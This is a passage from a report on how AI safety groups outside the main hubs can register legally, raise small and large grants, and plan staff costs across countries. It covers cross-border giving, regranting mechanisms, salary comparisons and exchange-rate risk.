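| German charitable company (gGmbH) | One founder is enough; notary; €25,000 in capital, half of it paid at the start | One to three months, including tax status | Same as the e.V. | Same as the e.V. |
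| French 1901-law association | Two people; declaration to the authorities | One or two weeks; a tax ruling can take six months | Free to campaign, but a political purpose can cost it the tax benefit | 66% of the gift off income tax, within a limit, if the work qualifies |
| Belgian association (ASBL) | Two founders; written statutes filed with a court | Days to a few weeks | Few limits | Only with separate approval, open to certain fields |
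| Belgian international association (AISBL) | Notary and a royal decree | Two to four months | Few limits | Same as the ASBL |
| Dutch foundation (*stichting*) with ANBI (public-benefit) status | One founder; notary | One or two weeks, then about two months for ANBI | No fixed cap, but at least 90% of its work must serve the public | Yes, for the part of a year's gifts between 1% and 10% of income |
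| Swiss association | Written statutes adopted at a meeting | A day; tax exemption can take months | Free to campaign, but politics must be secondary for tax exemption | Usually up to 20% of net income, if exempt |

Germany is the most difficult of these countries for a campaign group. In 2019 its Federal Fiscal Court ruled against Attac, a network critical of globalization, and held that influencing political opinion is not a charitable purpose in itself. A charity may take political positions if they serve a purpose on the statutory list, such as science or education, and remain secondary to that purpose. Technical researchers in Tübingen should have no trouble meeting this rule. An organization that exists to win a ban on certain AI systems would have to design its work to comply or give up tax-deductible donations.

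The forms also differ in who controls the organization. Members of an association can vote out its board. A Dutch foundation, the form PauseAI uses, has no members, so its board keeps control. This suits a small founding team that does not want to recruit voting members. The owners of a gGmbH control it but cannot take its profits. Once registered, the company can spend its €25,000 of capital on its work, so the capital requirement is more of a problem at founding than later.

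An ASBL is the quick choice for a team that needs a Brussels address and a bank account. An AISBL takes longer and costs more because it requires a notary and a decree, but it suits an association with members in several countries. Donations to either are not automatically tax-deductible, and the fields Belgium approves for deductibility, which include development aid and scientific research, may not cover a group that mainly comments on AI legislation.

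An American foundation does not need a European tax deduction, so a group funded by American grants can start with almost any of these forms. The wording of its statutes matters more, because an American tax adviser will have fewer questions if they already forbid private profit and give any remaining assets to another charity if the group dissolves. German charities must include similar clauses to get their tax status. A Swiss association can exist without them, but might have to add them before a foundation could treat it as equivalent to an American charity. Outside Europe, local law may also determine whether a group can accept foreign money at all, as India's Foreign Contribution (Regulation) Act (FCRA) does.

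### Gifts between EU countries

A donor in Paris who gives to an AI safety group in Berlin has a right to the same tax treatment as one who gives to a French charity, provided the group meets the same conditions. This right comes from *Persche*, a January 2009 ruling by the EU's Court of Justice. Hein Persche, a German tax adviser, had given goods worth about €18,000 to a care home in Portugal, and the German tax office refused him a deduction because the home was not in Germany. The court ruled that a country which allows deductions for gifts to its own charities cannot refuse them solely because the recipient is in another member state. The country must give the donor a chance to prove that the foreign charity meets the conditions that apply to domestic ones.

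Under the ruling, each country can still apply its own definition of charity and ask the donor for evidence, which may include statutes, accounts and proof of how the charity used the gift, often in translation. The French donor who gives €500 could save €330 in tax, but a professional translation of the Berlin group's statutes could cost more than that, and the tax office might still refuse the relief. The right is therefore most useful to people who make large gifts and can afford an adviser. Switzerland is outside the EU, so gifts to a Swiss association generally don't qualify under these national rules.

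Transnational Giving Europe, a network of foundations in about twenty countries, offers a way around the problem. The French donor gives to the network's partner in France and receives a French tax receipt. The German partner checks the Berlin group, and the French partner then forwards the money after deducting a fee. As with an American fiscal sponsor, a domestic charity stands between the donor and the foreign recipient. The arrangement works well for an occasional gift of several thousand euros, but the checks and fees make it much less practical for a group seeking hundreds of €20 donations.

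In September 2023 the European Commission proposed a directive to create the European cross-border association, a legal form that would have let an association register in one member state and operate in all the others. A group with staff in Berlin and Brussels could have worked in both places as one legal person. The directive would not have harmonized income tax, so a donor in Paris would still have had to satisfy the French tax office. The European Parliament's *European cross-border associations* (2024) records a March 2024 vote of 490 to 69 in favor, with 64 abstentions.

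The proposal then stalled among the national governments. In October 2025 the Commission announced that it would withdraw the proposal within six months. The annex to its work program, published by the Council of the EU, gives only general reasons for all the withdrawals it lists, including lack of progress, possible burdens and a poor fit with current priorities. Philea (2025), a network of European foundations, objected that the directive would have removed red tape and let public-benefit organizations gain recognition across borders. Civil Society Europe's *Work Programme 2026* (2025) pointed out that the Commission had already decided to close the unit that had worked on the proposal. In January 2026, Civil Society Europe's *Open Letter Stop the ECBA Withdrawal* (2026) asked Commission President Ursula von der Leyen to reverse the decision.

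ERA Portal Austria's *EUA calls on EC to revive directive on cross-border associations* (2026) reported on June 1 that the European Commission had withdrawn its proposal for the directive. The European University Association wants the EU institutions to revive it, partly because alliances of universities in different countries need a shared legal entity. Without the directive, a group with staff in Berlin and Brussels has to either operate abroad under two sets of national rules or set up a second organization with its own board and accounts.

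## Regranting and small grants

Many new groups raise their first money before they are legal entities. The grant is often a few thousand or tens of thousands of dollars, paid to a founder or a fiscal sponsor. These grant programs differ mainly in who decides and how long applicants wait for a decision.

### Manifund and the Long-Term Future Fund

Anyone can post a project on Manifund, with a budget and the smallest amount that would be useful. Visitors can comment or donate. Manifund's regrantors can each fund a project without a committee's approval. *Regranting in 2026*, Manifund's appeal to donors, reports that 13 regrantors gave away $2 million in 2025, an average of about $154,000 each. Manifund as a whole made 234 grants that year worth about $6 million, an average of about $26,000 per grant.

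If donors provide another $2 million, Manifund plans to start 10 to 15 regrantors with budgets of $100,000 each. With $5 million, it could give $200,000 each to 15 people with a good record and $50,000 each to 20 more. Manifund argues that location, contacts and expertise limit what any grantmaker can see, so a large group of people with small budgets should find projects that a foundation would miss. But it reports that many of its best regrantors have worked at AI laboratories, most of which are in or near the hubs, so adding more people with that background would not necessarily bring in anyone who knows the field in Nairobi.

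The Long-Term Future Fund, which opened in 2017 and is closing this year, took applications at any time and assigned each to a fund manager. Most managers were part-time and had other jobs in research, policy or running organizations, because the fund wanted its grants judged by people who did the kind of work it funded. According to *EA Funds is launching the Transformative AI Fund*, the fund made more than 820 grants totaling just under $35 million, an average of about $43,000 each. Its median response time was 29 days between January 2022 and April 2023, although at least one applicant waited about four months without an answer.

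### The S-process

The Survival and Flourishing Fund mainly gives away the money of Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype. It uses the S-process, short for "simulation process", in which several evaluators assess the same applications and software turns their assessments into grants. The fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* describes twelve evaluators, six on a main panel and three each on panels for freedom and fairness. For each application, an evaluator estimates how much good another dollar would do at every level of funding. For instance, the first $20,000 for a new course might do much more good than the fifth $20,000. Tallinn makes similar estimates about the evaluators to determine how much money each one directs, and he can adjust the final amounts.

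In 2026 Lightcone Infrastructure, the nonprofit behind the online forum LessWrong, opened a version of the S-process to other donors under the name Lightcone Commons. According to *Lightcone Commons* (Habryka, 2026), evaluators who want to fund the same project split the cost in proportion to their budgets, and any evaluator who wants to give more pays the extra alone.

Suppose donors give two evaluators money to grant: $200,000 to Ana and $100,000 to Ben. Both think a course in Cape Town is the best use of the first dollar. Ana thinks that once the course has $90,000, the next dollar would do more good at a fellowship in Nairobi. Ben would keep funding the course until it has $150,000, then fund a translation project.

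Ana has twice Ben's budget, so she pays $60,000 of the first $90,000 and he pays $30,000. Ben then pays the next $60,000 alone. He has $10,000 left for the translation, and Ana has $140,000 for the fellowship.

| Invented project | Ana pays | Ben pays | Project receives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Course in Cape Town | $60,000 | $90,000 | $150,000 |
| Fellowship in Nairobi | $140,000 | $0 | $140,000 |
| Translation | $0 | $10,000 | $10,000 |
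| **Total** | **$200,000** | **$100,000** | **$300,000** |

If Ana had no interest in the course, Ben would spend his whole $100,000 on it, the course would get $50,000 less, and the translation would get nothing. One enthusiastic evaluator can therefore fund a project that nobody else likes, but a second supporter makes the first one's budget go further, so Habryka advises evaluators to rank many more projects than their own budgets could cover.

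The Survival and Flourishing Fund also calculates what an imaginary evaluator with everyone's average views would support. This can help a project that several people rate fairly highly but nobody ranks first.

A full round at the Survival and Flourishing Fund takes six to eight months. To shorten the wait, the fund lets trusted individuals approve advances called speculation grants, which most recipients receive within a month of approval. An advance also guarantees that the evaluators will consider the application in the next round. More than 95% of the applications evaluated in past rounds had an advance, so persuading one of these individuals is in practice the first stage of the process.

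Lightcone Commons plans to run a funding round every three months. Applications for the first round closed on August 22, 2026, and recommendations were planned for two months later. Successful applicants could expect the money within a month of the recommendations, or later if they were outside the United States. A group that just missed the deadline would wait five months for a decision.

Donors can also give individuals a budget for immediate grants. If one of them advances a project $10,000, the first $10,000 the project wins in the next round refills that person's budget. The project gets its money earlier, but the advance does not add to its total. Habryka hopes that in later rounds most successful applicants will receive at least part of their funding within one or two weeks of applying. Donors pay a fee of 5% on top of their grants, of which 2% goes to the evaluators.

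The number of applications has strained the original process. In *Introducing Lightcone Commons*, Mowshowitz, a writer and four-time evaluator for the Survival and Flourishing Fund, reported having over 200 applications to consider in 2026. The fund expected evaluators to spend about 30 hours on the round, or about nine minutes per application. Mowshowitz has sometimes spent several times as long.

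Lightcone lets evaluators ignore subjects they don't know. A screening team still reads every application, but an unfamiliar group can no longer count on every evaluator at least skimming its proposal. A group in Nairobi, for example, needs at least one evaluator interested in building the field in Africa. Donors can bring in their own evaluators, which would be one way to add someone with that interest.

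### BlueDot, urgent gaps and Foresight's Berlin site

Under the early rules in BlueDot Impact's *Rapid Grants for BlueDot Projects*, only current course participants and facilitators could apply for its fast grants, and they could not normally pay themselves for their time. *We've given out $50,000 in rapid grants* describes the first 77, which averaged about $650 and mostly paid for computing time and access to AI models. The grants now go up to $20,000 and can cover time and living costs, according to BlueDot Impact's *Career Transition Grants*.

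BlueDot Impact's grant application takes about 15 minutes. Its *Grants* lists 1,359 rapid grants totaling $4.3 million, or about $3,200 each. The 19 seed grants for new projects and organizations average about $79,000 and can be as large as $200,000. Both programs also fund work on biological threats, so not all of this money went to AI safety.

The AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund looks for funding gaps that need filling before the next grant round. JueYan Zhang, a former portfolio manager at BlackRock, founded it in 2023. The fund does not take general applications, so a founder abroad probably needs an introduction or a project the fund has already noticed. Some of its money can still reach groups abroad through other programs, such as the UK AI Security Institute's Alignment Project.

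The Foresight Institute prefers grantees who will work at its sites in San Francisco or Berlin, either regularly or for dedicated periods. A team in Warsaw could reasonably spend a few weeks in Berlin, but one in Cape Town would have to pay for long flights and accommodation. In its 2026 call, the institute offered typical grants of $30,000 to $100,000 and said it would consider applications for money alone only in exceptional cases. Staff review each proposal and send the strong ones to technical advisers, a process that takes about three months after the deadline.

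| Program | Who decides | Size of grant | Time to a decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| BlueDot rapid grants | Staff | About $3,200 on average, $20,000 at most | Under two hours for AI Safety Poland |
| Manifund, 2025 | Regrantors and other donors | About $26,000 on average | Sometimes days |
| Long-Term Future Fund, 2017–2026 | Mostly part-time fund managers | About $43,000 on average | Median of 29 days in 2022–23 |
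| Foresight nodes | Staff and technical advisers | Typically $30,000–$100,000 | About three months after the deadline |
| BlueDot seed grants | Staff | About $79,000 on average | About four weeks |
| Lightcone Commons | Evaluators and donors | Depends on the donors | Two to five months; advances sooner |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund, 2025 | Evaluators and Tallinn | $390,000 on average, median about $240,000 | Six to eight months; advances sooner |

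The Survival and Flourishing Fund's 2025 awards are much larger than the other programs' typical grants. For a group outside the hubs, the fund's advances work like small grants, and its full awards work more like a foundation's large grants.

### Projects in Africa, India and Central Europe

The Prague group that studies complex systems has grown quickly with this money. In 2025 the Survival and Flourishing Fund recommended $706,000 for it, about twelve times its 2023 award, with both sums for general support. The three evaluators on the freedom panel accounted for $689,000 of the 2025 recommendation, and the main panel for $17,000. With a different freedom panel, the group might have received very little. The increase came from the same funder, so it is not an example of a small grant attracting larger donors.

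In the same round, Kenya's ILINA Program, which trains and supports African researchers, received a recommendation of $369,000 for general support. The main panel, the fairness panel and the imaginary average evaluator all contributed, so the award depended less on a few people. ILINA had won $210,000 of it as speculation grants before the round ended. The formal recipient is the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative, an American charity. The Singapore AI Safety Hub's $336,000 also went through another organization, Impact Academy Limited.

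South African projects have had less money. In January 2023 the Long-Term Future Fund gave Benjamin Sturgeon $12,000, according to a grant record copied by Longterm Wiki. The grant paid for four months of independent research and field-building, including reading groups, research projects and hackathons. The record has no information about the results. Manifund lists Carmen Csilla Medina's project to bring more people into AI safety in South Africa as complete. It raised $656, which is enough for a few events but far too little to employ anyone.

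AI Safety India sought funding on Manifund for *Fundamentals of Safe AI*, a free ten-week online course for at least 100 people that would combine theory with coding exercises and a final project. The group asked for at least $6,710, most of it for software, with volunteers doing all the teaching and organizing. With $34,210, it could also have paid its staff and facilitators. The project raised no money and received no public comments.

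No donor explained why, so the group did not learn from the listing what it should change. There are several plausible reasons. The organizers had run courses before, but this was their first dedicated fundraising effort. The budget included $1,500 each for Zoom and Google Meet, and a careful donor might have asked why one course needed both. Sending money to India is also difficult.

Small grants have also funded other work abroad, such as AI Safety Poland's local events. Manifund has listed a project to translate BlueDot's course into Brazilian Portuguese. Most of these records list each grant's recipient and purpose but include little about results, so they are better evidence that small funders can reach distant groups than that the grants had lasting effects.

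### What a first grant can do

A small grant can let people try an idea before they leave a job or set up an organization. EA Funds argues that a first $25,000 often determines whether a pilot project happens, and that many large funders do not make grants of that size. It also points out that founders must weigh months of uncertain fundraising against a secure job. Fast funding makes starting a project less risky, especially for people with little savings.

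These grants also require much less work from the applicant. BlueDot's form takes 15 minutes, while a typical Coefficient investigation takes roughly 20 hours of an applicant's time. Lightcone Commons asks only four questions, about the work, the use of the money, the people and the practical details. It also provides fiscal sponsorship to individuals whose work counts as charitable, whereas the Survival and Flourishing Fund requires individuals to find a sponsor before applying.

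A completed project gives the group something to show larger funders. Manifund's best example is Timaeus, a research group that got its initial funding of $143,000 from four regrantors in August 2023. It later merged with Resolution, which received $160 million from Coefficient this year. Manifund calculated that if the $143,000 had been an investment in a company, it would have grown 53-fold, to $7.6 million, which is more than the $5.2 million Manifund had spent on regranting since the program began.

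The Timaeus calculation shows that a tiny project can become part of a large organization, but it is a poor measure of the program's overall value. Manifund chose Timaeus as an example after seeing how it turned out, and the estimate treats money raised later as research success. Other people and funders also contributed to that growth. None of the six successes Manifund highlights is a group in Africa, India or Latin America, so they give little idea of how likely a founder there is to succeed in the same way.

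### Where small grants fall short

Sturgeon's grant lasted four months. Because an answer typically takes a month, anyone on such a grant has to apply for the next one by the third month, when there may be little to report. Larger teams have to combine many grants. The hypothetical nonprofit with costs of €300,000 a year would need about a dozen average-sized Manifund grants every year, even if a euro were worth only a dollar.

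Small programs can also close. In *Closing the LTFF*, Caleb Parikh, the outgoing head of the Long-Term Future Fund, attributed its closure to the managers having other valuable work and more funders making similar grants. Some of the grants Parikh found most exciting also took a lot of staff time and created legal or reputational risks for the Centre for Effective Altruism, the charity that hosts the fund. They included grants to individuals, companies and projects close to policy work. Founders who have not yet registered an organization may need grants made to them as individuals.

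Applicants faced possible delays while the fund wound down. Its managers planned to distribute up to three-quarters of the remaining money, mainly through the first Lightcone round, and to use the rest to start the Transformative AI Fund. Lightcone imported most of the pending applications that applicants had agreed to share, so those applicants did not have to start again.

The new fund starts with about $1 million and typically makes grants under $150,000. EA Funds has hired a full-time head, Lowe Lundin, and says quick, reliable answers are a priority, but it will not promise a response time until it is confident it can meet it. It warned applicants to expect longer waits in the first few months. Giving What We Can's *Our plans for the Risks and Resilience Fund* schedules an independent evaluation for early 2027, when the new fund should have a record to assess.

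Personal contacts help at almost every program. BlueDot Impact tells *Rapid Grants* applicants that they are more likely to succeed if they have taken or taught one of its courses, or are active in the AI safety or biosecurity community. For someone in Nairobi, taking an online course is easier than meeting a grantmaker in San Francisco. EA Funds addresses the need for contacts by accepting applications from anyone at any time, because it expects some of its best grants to go to ideas it would not have thought to request. Lightcone's evaluators can recommend groups that have not applied, but only groups they have heard of.

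Even when the application is simple, the main obstacle for some founders is their country. BlueDot cannot send money to 23 countries and territories, including India, China and ten in Africa. Lightcone Commons' *Apply for funding* says it is "approximately impossible" to send money to Russia or India. The Survival and Flourishing Fund can support charities in any country that the United States does not regard as an adversary, but it normally funds companies only in the United States, Britain, Canada and Australia.

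Matching pledges cause a different problem for groups with few local donors, because recipients get the money only if they raise funds elsewhere. Tallinn's 2025 round included $9.7 million in matching pledges, or 28% of the total recommended. The fund says matching encourages other donors to give and makes groups more independent. The Prague group's $706,000 included $306,000 in matching pledges. If Tallinn gave three dollars for every dollar from others, the group would need to raise $102,000 to receive the full $306,000. At 50 cents per dollar, it would need to raise $612,000.

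Groups can move from small grants to core funding, as the general support for those in Prague and Kenya shows. But the Survival and Flourishing Fund requires a new application for each round, changes its evaluators, and warns that past support does not guarantee more. A group with three employees that relies on this funding cannot safely sign a two-year lease.

EA Funds leaves larger grants to others because it thinks institutional funders already serve established organizations well. This is reasonable for a Bay Area group that Coefficient's staff know, but it works less well for a group in Cape Town or Bengaluru that needs more than $150,000 and has no contact at a large foundation. Astralis Foundation's call for work on middle powers offered some of these groups a chance at larger grants, but it covered only that subject and closed on October 23.

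## Pay and the cost of living

The number of people a group can employ on a grant depends on the size of the grant, the group's other costs, salaries, and the contributions that employers must pay on top of salaries for pensions, health care and other insurance:

**Staff-years = (grant − other costs) ÷ (gross salary × (1 + employer contribution rate))**

One staff-year is a full-time job for one year. Gross salary is pay before the employee's own taxes and contributions.

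### One grant at seven salaries

The invented euro-area nonprofit has €240,000 a year for staff after its other costs. Suppose it works in Berlin and pays each person €49,200, the middle of the salary range that interface, a technology policy think tank in Berlin, advertised in early 2026 for a *Policy Researcher in AI Systems, Markets & Governance*. GTAI's *Social Insurance System*, a guide from Germany's trade and investment agency, puts the employer's contributions at about 21% of gross pay, but the individual rates add up to 22.2% when half of the average supplementary health premium is included. At 22.2%, each person costs about €60,100, so the grant pays for about four people.

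In San Francisco, the Center for AI Safety's *Research Engineer* notice offered $140,000 to $200,000. The California Employment Development Department's *2026 Federal and State Payroll Taxes* lists employer taxes of 6.2% on salary up to $184,500 and 1.45% on the whole salary, plus small charges on the first $7,000. These add 7.9% to a salary of $170,000, the midpoint of the range, so the same grant pays for 1.5 people. The actual number of people is lower because the center also pays for health insurance and contributes to staff pensions.

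Pay in Cape Town varies greatly by employer. Principles of Intelligence's *Research Manager* offered a contractor $6,000 to $9,000 a month, plus free housing, to help run an AI safety fellowship there in 2026–27. A full year at the middle of that range would cost $90,000, with no employer contributions. *AI in Science Postdoctoral Fellow*, from AIMS, a mathematics institute in the city, offered R550,000, or about $32,000. *SKA-Mid Senior Operations Scientist*, from SKAO, an international telescope organization, offered R990,000 to R1.3 million. South African employers pay little on top of such salaries. *What is SDL?*, from SARS, the tax authority, describes a 1% skills levy on payrolls above R500,000 a year, from which some charities are exempt. Employers also pay 1% for unemployment insurance, on pay up to R17,712 a month, according to BDO's *Tax Guide 2025*.

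The pay figures for Prague and India come from outside AI safety. *Research Fellow / Postdoc positions*, from the Institute of Computer Science of the Czech Academy of Sciences, offered 54,000 to 72,000 koruna a month, and PwC's *Czech Republic* lists employer contributions of 33.8%. The job-board page *AI safety & security controls* lists a remote AI research engineer in India at 2 to 3 million rupees a year, which is weak evidence of what a safety group in Bengaluru would pay. According to Taxmann's *EPF Act under Code on Social Security 2020*, India's compulsory provident fund applies to employers with at least twenty staff, so a smaller group could owe nothing. A larger one could limit its contribution to 1,800 rupees a month per person under the rules in KPMG's *New Social Security Schemes 2026*.

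The table uses the middle of each range and assumed exchange rates of $1.15 and 24 koruna to the euro, and 17 rand and 90 rupees to the dollar.

| Job | Gross pay per year | Employer rate | Staff-years from €240,000 ($276,000) |
|---|---|---|---|
| San Francisco, AI safety research engineer | $170,000 | 7.9% | 1.5 |
| Cape Town, AI safety research manager | $90,000 | 0% (contractor) | 3.1 |
| Berlin, AI policy researcher | €49,200 | 22.2% | 4.0 |
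| Cape Town, telescope scientist | R1,145,000 | 1.2% | 4.0 |
| Prague, computer science postdoc | CZK 756,000 | 33.8% | 5.7 |
| Cape Town, AI postdoc | R550,000 | 1.4% | 8.4 |
| India, AI research engineer | INR 2,500,000 | 0% (small employer) | 9.9 |

At the salary an AI safety organization advertised in Cape Town, the grant pays for fewer people than it would in Berlin. Paying the Cape Town postdoc's salary instead would nearly triple that number. The choice of pay level within Cape Town therefore makes about as much difference as the choice between San Francisco and Berlin.

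Part of the gap between cities comes from comparing different jobs, since engineers usually earn more than policy researchers. Pay also differs between employers in the same region. METR, a Berkeley nonprofit that studies what AI systems can do without human help, offered $250,000 to $450,000 for a *Member of Technical Staff, Research*. Even the bottom of that range would use almost the whole $276,000 on one person. In Europe, Forethought offered £75,000 to £100,000 for an *Operations Associate / Manager* in Oxford. That is far more than the Berlin researcher earns, though Forethought considers the job entry-level to mid-seniority. The job board AI Safety Careers listed a chief of staff post at a Paris policy group at €65,000 to €95,000.

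### Costs that do not fall

Cloud computing costs about the same in Cape Town as in San Francisco, and for technical groups this cost can matter more than salaries. *Anthropic Opens AI Safety Fellows Program With $15K Monthly Compute* (Almeida, 2026) reports that each fellow receives $3,850 a week, or about $16,700 a month, plus about $15,000 a month for computing. Other research needs very little computing. Manifund's *Fund a Fellow for the Cooperative AI Research Fellowship* describes a three-month program in Cape Town that cost about $20,500 per fellow, including roughly $400 (2%) for computing.

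Flights, conference fees and laptops also cost about the same everywhere, and a group that employs more people needs more of them. The next table compares the San Francisco engineer with the Cape Town postdoc. It adds an invented $10,000 a year per person for travel and equipment, then computing at Anthropic's rate of $15,000 a month.

| Costs per person | San Francisco | Cape Town | Cape Town's advantage |
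|---|---|---|---|
| Pay and contributions only | 1.5 staff-years | 8.4 staff-years | 5.6 times |
| Plus travel and equipment | 1.4 | 6.4 | 4.5 times |
| Plus $180,000 a year of computing | 0.7 | 1.2 | 1.7 times |

Low salaries help policy groups, training programs and theorists more than teams that train or test large models. Distance raises travel costs in Cape Town, and many African researchers need visas to attend conferences in Europe or the United States. But visas are also a reason to work in Cape Town, where the fellowship's organizers wanted to offer a place to international researchers who face restrictive rules elsewhere.

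Some researchers are no cheaper to hire outside the hubs, because they could work for a hub employer without moving. FAR.AI, a research nonprofit based in Berkeley, hires remotely in most countries. It advertised a research engineer post at $100,000 to $190,000, depending on experience and location, and a senior research engineer post at $150,000 to $250,000. The senior post required only two hours of overlap with the Berkeley working day, which in Cape Town means working in the evening.

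For such people, comparisons of price levels overstate the saving. A consumer price index measures what households pay for rent, food, transport and other goods, but the salary an employer has to offer a researcher depends on what else the researcher could earn. Suppose prices in Cape Town were 40% of those in San Francisco. Scaling down the $170,000 salary would give $68,000, and the grant would pay for 4.1 people. But an engineer with an offer from FAR.AI could earn at least $100,000 there, and at that salary the grant would pay for only 2.8 people. Staff also have some expenses that don't fall with local prices, such as flights, electronics and foreign student debt.

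Few people can get a job at FAR.AI, so this limit applies mainly to experienced engineers and researchers. An event organizer in Warsaw or a specialist in South African law gets fewer job offers from Berkeley.

### How employers set pay

Under **one global scale**, pay depends on experience and role, not location. Principles of Intelligence comes close to this in its Cape Town post, where it quotes pay in dollars, bases it on experience and mentions no discount for location. However, a post in a single city is weak evidence of a global scale.

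**A location-adjusted scale** starts from a common salary and reduces it in cheaper places. Giving What We Can, a charity that encourages people to pledge part of their income, adjusts half of base salary for the local cost of living. For someone living where prices are half of Oxford's, a base of £40,000 becomes £30,000, because only £20,000 of it is halved. The charity then adds as much as £10,000 for experience, and a bonus for a few jobs, such as software engineering, for which other employers pay very well.

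Coefficient Giving adjusts pay less for location. Its *Grantmakers & Senior Generalists, Global Catastrophic Risks* (2026) lists starting pay of $151,800 to $319,500 across four levels of grantmaker. Pay within each level depends on team and location, and the bottom of the range is about 20% below the top, so living somewhere cheap lowers a new grantmaker's pay by at most that much. Staff outside the US receive in cash the part of their pay that US staff receive as a pension contribution.

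The Long-Term Future Fund usually based its grants to people trying out alignment research on a share of their market wage. A guest manager of the fund described a norm of 70% of what the applicant could earn in industry, meant to discourage people from applying just for the money. But someone who could earn $300,000 would probably get less than 70%, and someone who could earn $50,000 might get the full $50,000 or more. Without these exceptions, the rule would give $119,000 to the San Francisco engineer and less than $20,000 to the Indian one.

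University teams often cannot choose their own pay policy. The mAI Alignment Lab's *Full-Time Research Assistant Position (E13, 100%) in Reasoning Models and AI Safety* advertised a job in Bonn at grade E13 of the public pay scale for German states. A public scale saves the team from negotiating each salary but makes it hard to match an outside offer.

A job might pay $100,000 in a hub, while in another city prices are half as high and similar local jobs pay $30,000. Leaving out employer contributions, the $276,000 would then pay for very different numbers of people depending on the policy.

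| Policy | Pay in the cheaper city | Staff-years |
|---|---|---|
| One global scale | $100,000 | 2.8 |
| Location discount of 20% | $80,000 | 3.5 |
| Half of pay adjusted for prices | $75,000 | 3.7 |
| All of pay adjusted for prices | $50,000 | 5.5 |
| 70% of the local market wage | $21,000 | 13.1 |

Partly adjusting salaries for the local cost of living is a compromise. A single global salary is worth much less to someone whose family or work keeps them in an expensive city, while full adjustment pays people more for choosing to live in one. An employer that requires staff to live in Geneva has a good reason to adjust pay for Geneva's prices, but less reason to do so for a remote worker who prefers to live there.

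### Housing as part of the pay

A group can also lower the pay its staff need by housing them. *Grantee Residency* describes a house for people working on AI safety and other catastrophic risks, where residents pay between nothing and £900 a month for a room and vegan food. They live with 15 to 20 others, initially for six weeks and for up to a year in total. At the top rate, a year's housing and food costs £10,800, so a grantee could live there on a much smaller grant than they would need to rent a flat in London.

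Programs that last a few months use the same method. The Cape Town fellowship spent about 10% of its budget on accommodation, or roughly $680 per fellow per month. According to *Cooperative AI Research Fellowship*, fellows also received workday meals, travel support and a $3,000 monthly stipend. Shared housing suits single people on short projects but is much less useful to a researcher with children or a partner who works elsewhere.

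### Hiring through an employer of record

A group with no legal entity in a country can hire someone there through an employer of record, a local company that acts as the person's legal employer. According to Rivermate, which sells this service, the group chooses the candidate and directs their daily work, while the employer of record signs a local employment contract, runs the payroll and pays the taxes and contributions. *Employer of Record (EOR) in the Czech Republic* (Donnelly, 2026), a guide from another vendor, says a group can hire someone this way in one to two weeks.

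FAR.AI employs its own staff directly in the United States and Singapore. Elsewhere it uses an employer of record or hires people as contractors.

The group still has to pay the local contributions and the firm's fee. If the fee were €500 a month per person, a group with four staff would pay €24,000 a year, or 10% of the invented nonprofit's pay budget. At that price the service makes sense for one researcher in Prague, but a team of four would soon save money by registering its own organization.

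A contractor costs the group less than an employee because the group pays no employer contributions, but the contractor has to pay for their own insurance, pension and time off. In the Czech Republic, ČSSZ's *Premium rates* lists a social security rate of 29.2% for the self-employed, against 7.1% for employees. A contractor's fee is therefore worth less than the same amount in salary. If the contractor works like an employee, the authorities may treat the arrangement as employment and demand the unpaid contributions.

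### Exchange-rate losses

A group that receives dollars and pays salaries in another currency loses money when the dollar falls against that currency. Suppose an American foundation grants the invented nonprofit $345,000, which covers its annual budget of €300,000 at $1.15 to the euro. If the euro rises to $1.25 before the payment arrives, the grant is worth €276,000. The €24,000 shortfall is almost one month of the group's costs, or nearly five months of one person's pay and contributions.

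The rand can move further. If it strengthens from 17 to 15 to the dollar, the value of the same grant falls from R5,865,000 to R5,175,000. That loss of R690,000 is more than the AI postdoc in Cape Town costs for a year. A stronger dollar would bring a similar gain, but a small group usually finds it easier to do without an extra hire than to dismiss someone halfway through a contract.

Converting a grant to local currency on arrival protects a group from later exchange-rate changes, but not from changes between approval and payment or before a second-year installment. The funder bears that risk if the grant is fixed in euros or rand, and staff bear it if they are paid in dollars. The research manager's $7,500 a month is worth R127,500 at R17 to the dollar and R112,500 at R15.

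### The case for cheaper places, and the objections

AI Safety South Africa, which ran the Cape Town fellowship, had received $117,000 from Open Philanthropy for general support. If spent entirely on salaries, the grant would pay the San Francisco engineer for about eight months or a Cape Town postdoc for about three and a half years. If the two do work of similar value, a funder should want to employ many more people in Cape Town. Over 1,000 people applied to the fellowship, so there was no shortage of interest, although they came from all over the world.

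Some comparisons exaggerate the savings from cheaper locations. Thirteen weeks of Anthropic's stipend and computing cost about $95,000, enough for more than four Cape Town fellows, but computing accounts for about 60% of the difference. In an online discussion, an organizer planning research hubs in cheaper places guessed that $150,000 a year would hire three top Eastern European professors. After Czech employer contributions, each would have a salary of about 65,000 koruna a month, which is within the Prague institute's range for postdocs. The guess looks reasonable for junior researchers but optimistic for famous ones. Another participant replied that a top professor who asked for $50,000 a year to work on AI safety would get it immediately, but that such people were not applying.

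One objection to location-based pay is that colleagues earn different salaries for the same work. A global pay scale avoids this but creates a pay gap with local institutions. The research manager's $90,000 is nearly three times the AI postdoc's salary in the same city, so a safety group that pays at that level could draw staff away from the universities it hopes to work with.

Low pay also makes it easier for organizations in the hubs to recruit a group's best people. OpenAI's *Researcher, Alignment* offered $295,000 to $500,000 plus equity for a job in San Francisco. METR's *Careers* promises base salaries "competitive with top AI labs" and paid relocation. Other programs recruit worldwide for placements with established organizations. Impact Academy's *Launching Applications for the Global AI Safety Fellowship 2025!* said fellows who performed well would have reliable opportunities to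 stay with their host full-time. There seem to be no figures on how many people leave non-hub groups this way. The group loses what it invested in training each person who leaves, but a funder may not mind if that person goes on doing safety research in Berkeley.

Low salaries do less to solve a shortage of experienced mentors. The Cape Town fellowship relied on mentors at institutions such as MIT, Oxford and Google DeepMind, and also paid for research managers on site. A permanent team would need its own senior people. If the hypothetical group hired an experienced researcher as a contractor for $150,000, the bottom of FAR.AI's senior pay range, the remaining $126,000 would pay for 3.8 Cape Town postdocs. The team would have just under five people instead of more than eight, but that is still over three times as many as the grant would employ in San Francisco.

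## Public research grants

The European Research Council (ERC), the EU's main funder of research that scientists propose themselves, offers up to €1.5 million over five years to a researcher who is starting a team. The maximum grant works out to €300,000 a year, which would cover the hypothetical euro-area nonprofit's whole budget. But nearly all of these grants go to universities, hospitals and established research institutes.

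### European Research Council grants

Applicants can have any nationality and live anywhere when they apply, but they need a host institution in the EU or an associated country. Associated countries, such as Britain, Switzerland and Norway, have joined the EU's research program by agreement. The ERC's 2027 work program (ERC, 2026) sets different limits for each type of grant.

| Grant | Who can apply | Maximum | Longest duration |
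|---|---|---|---|
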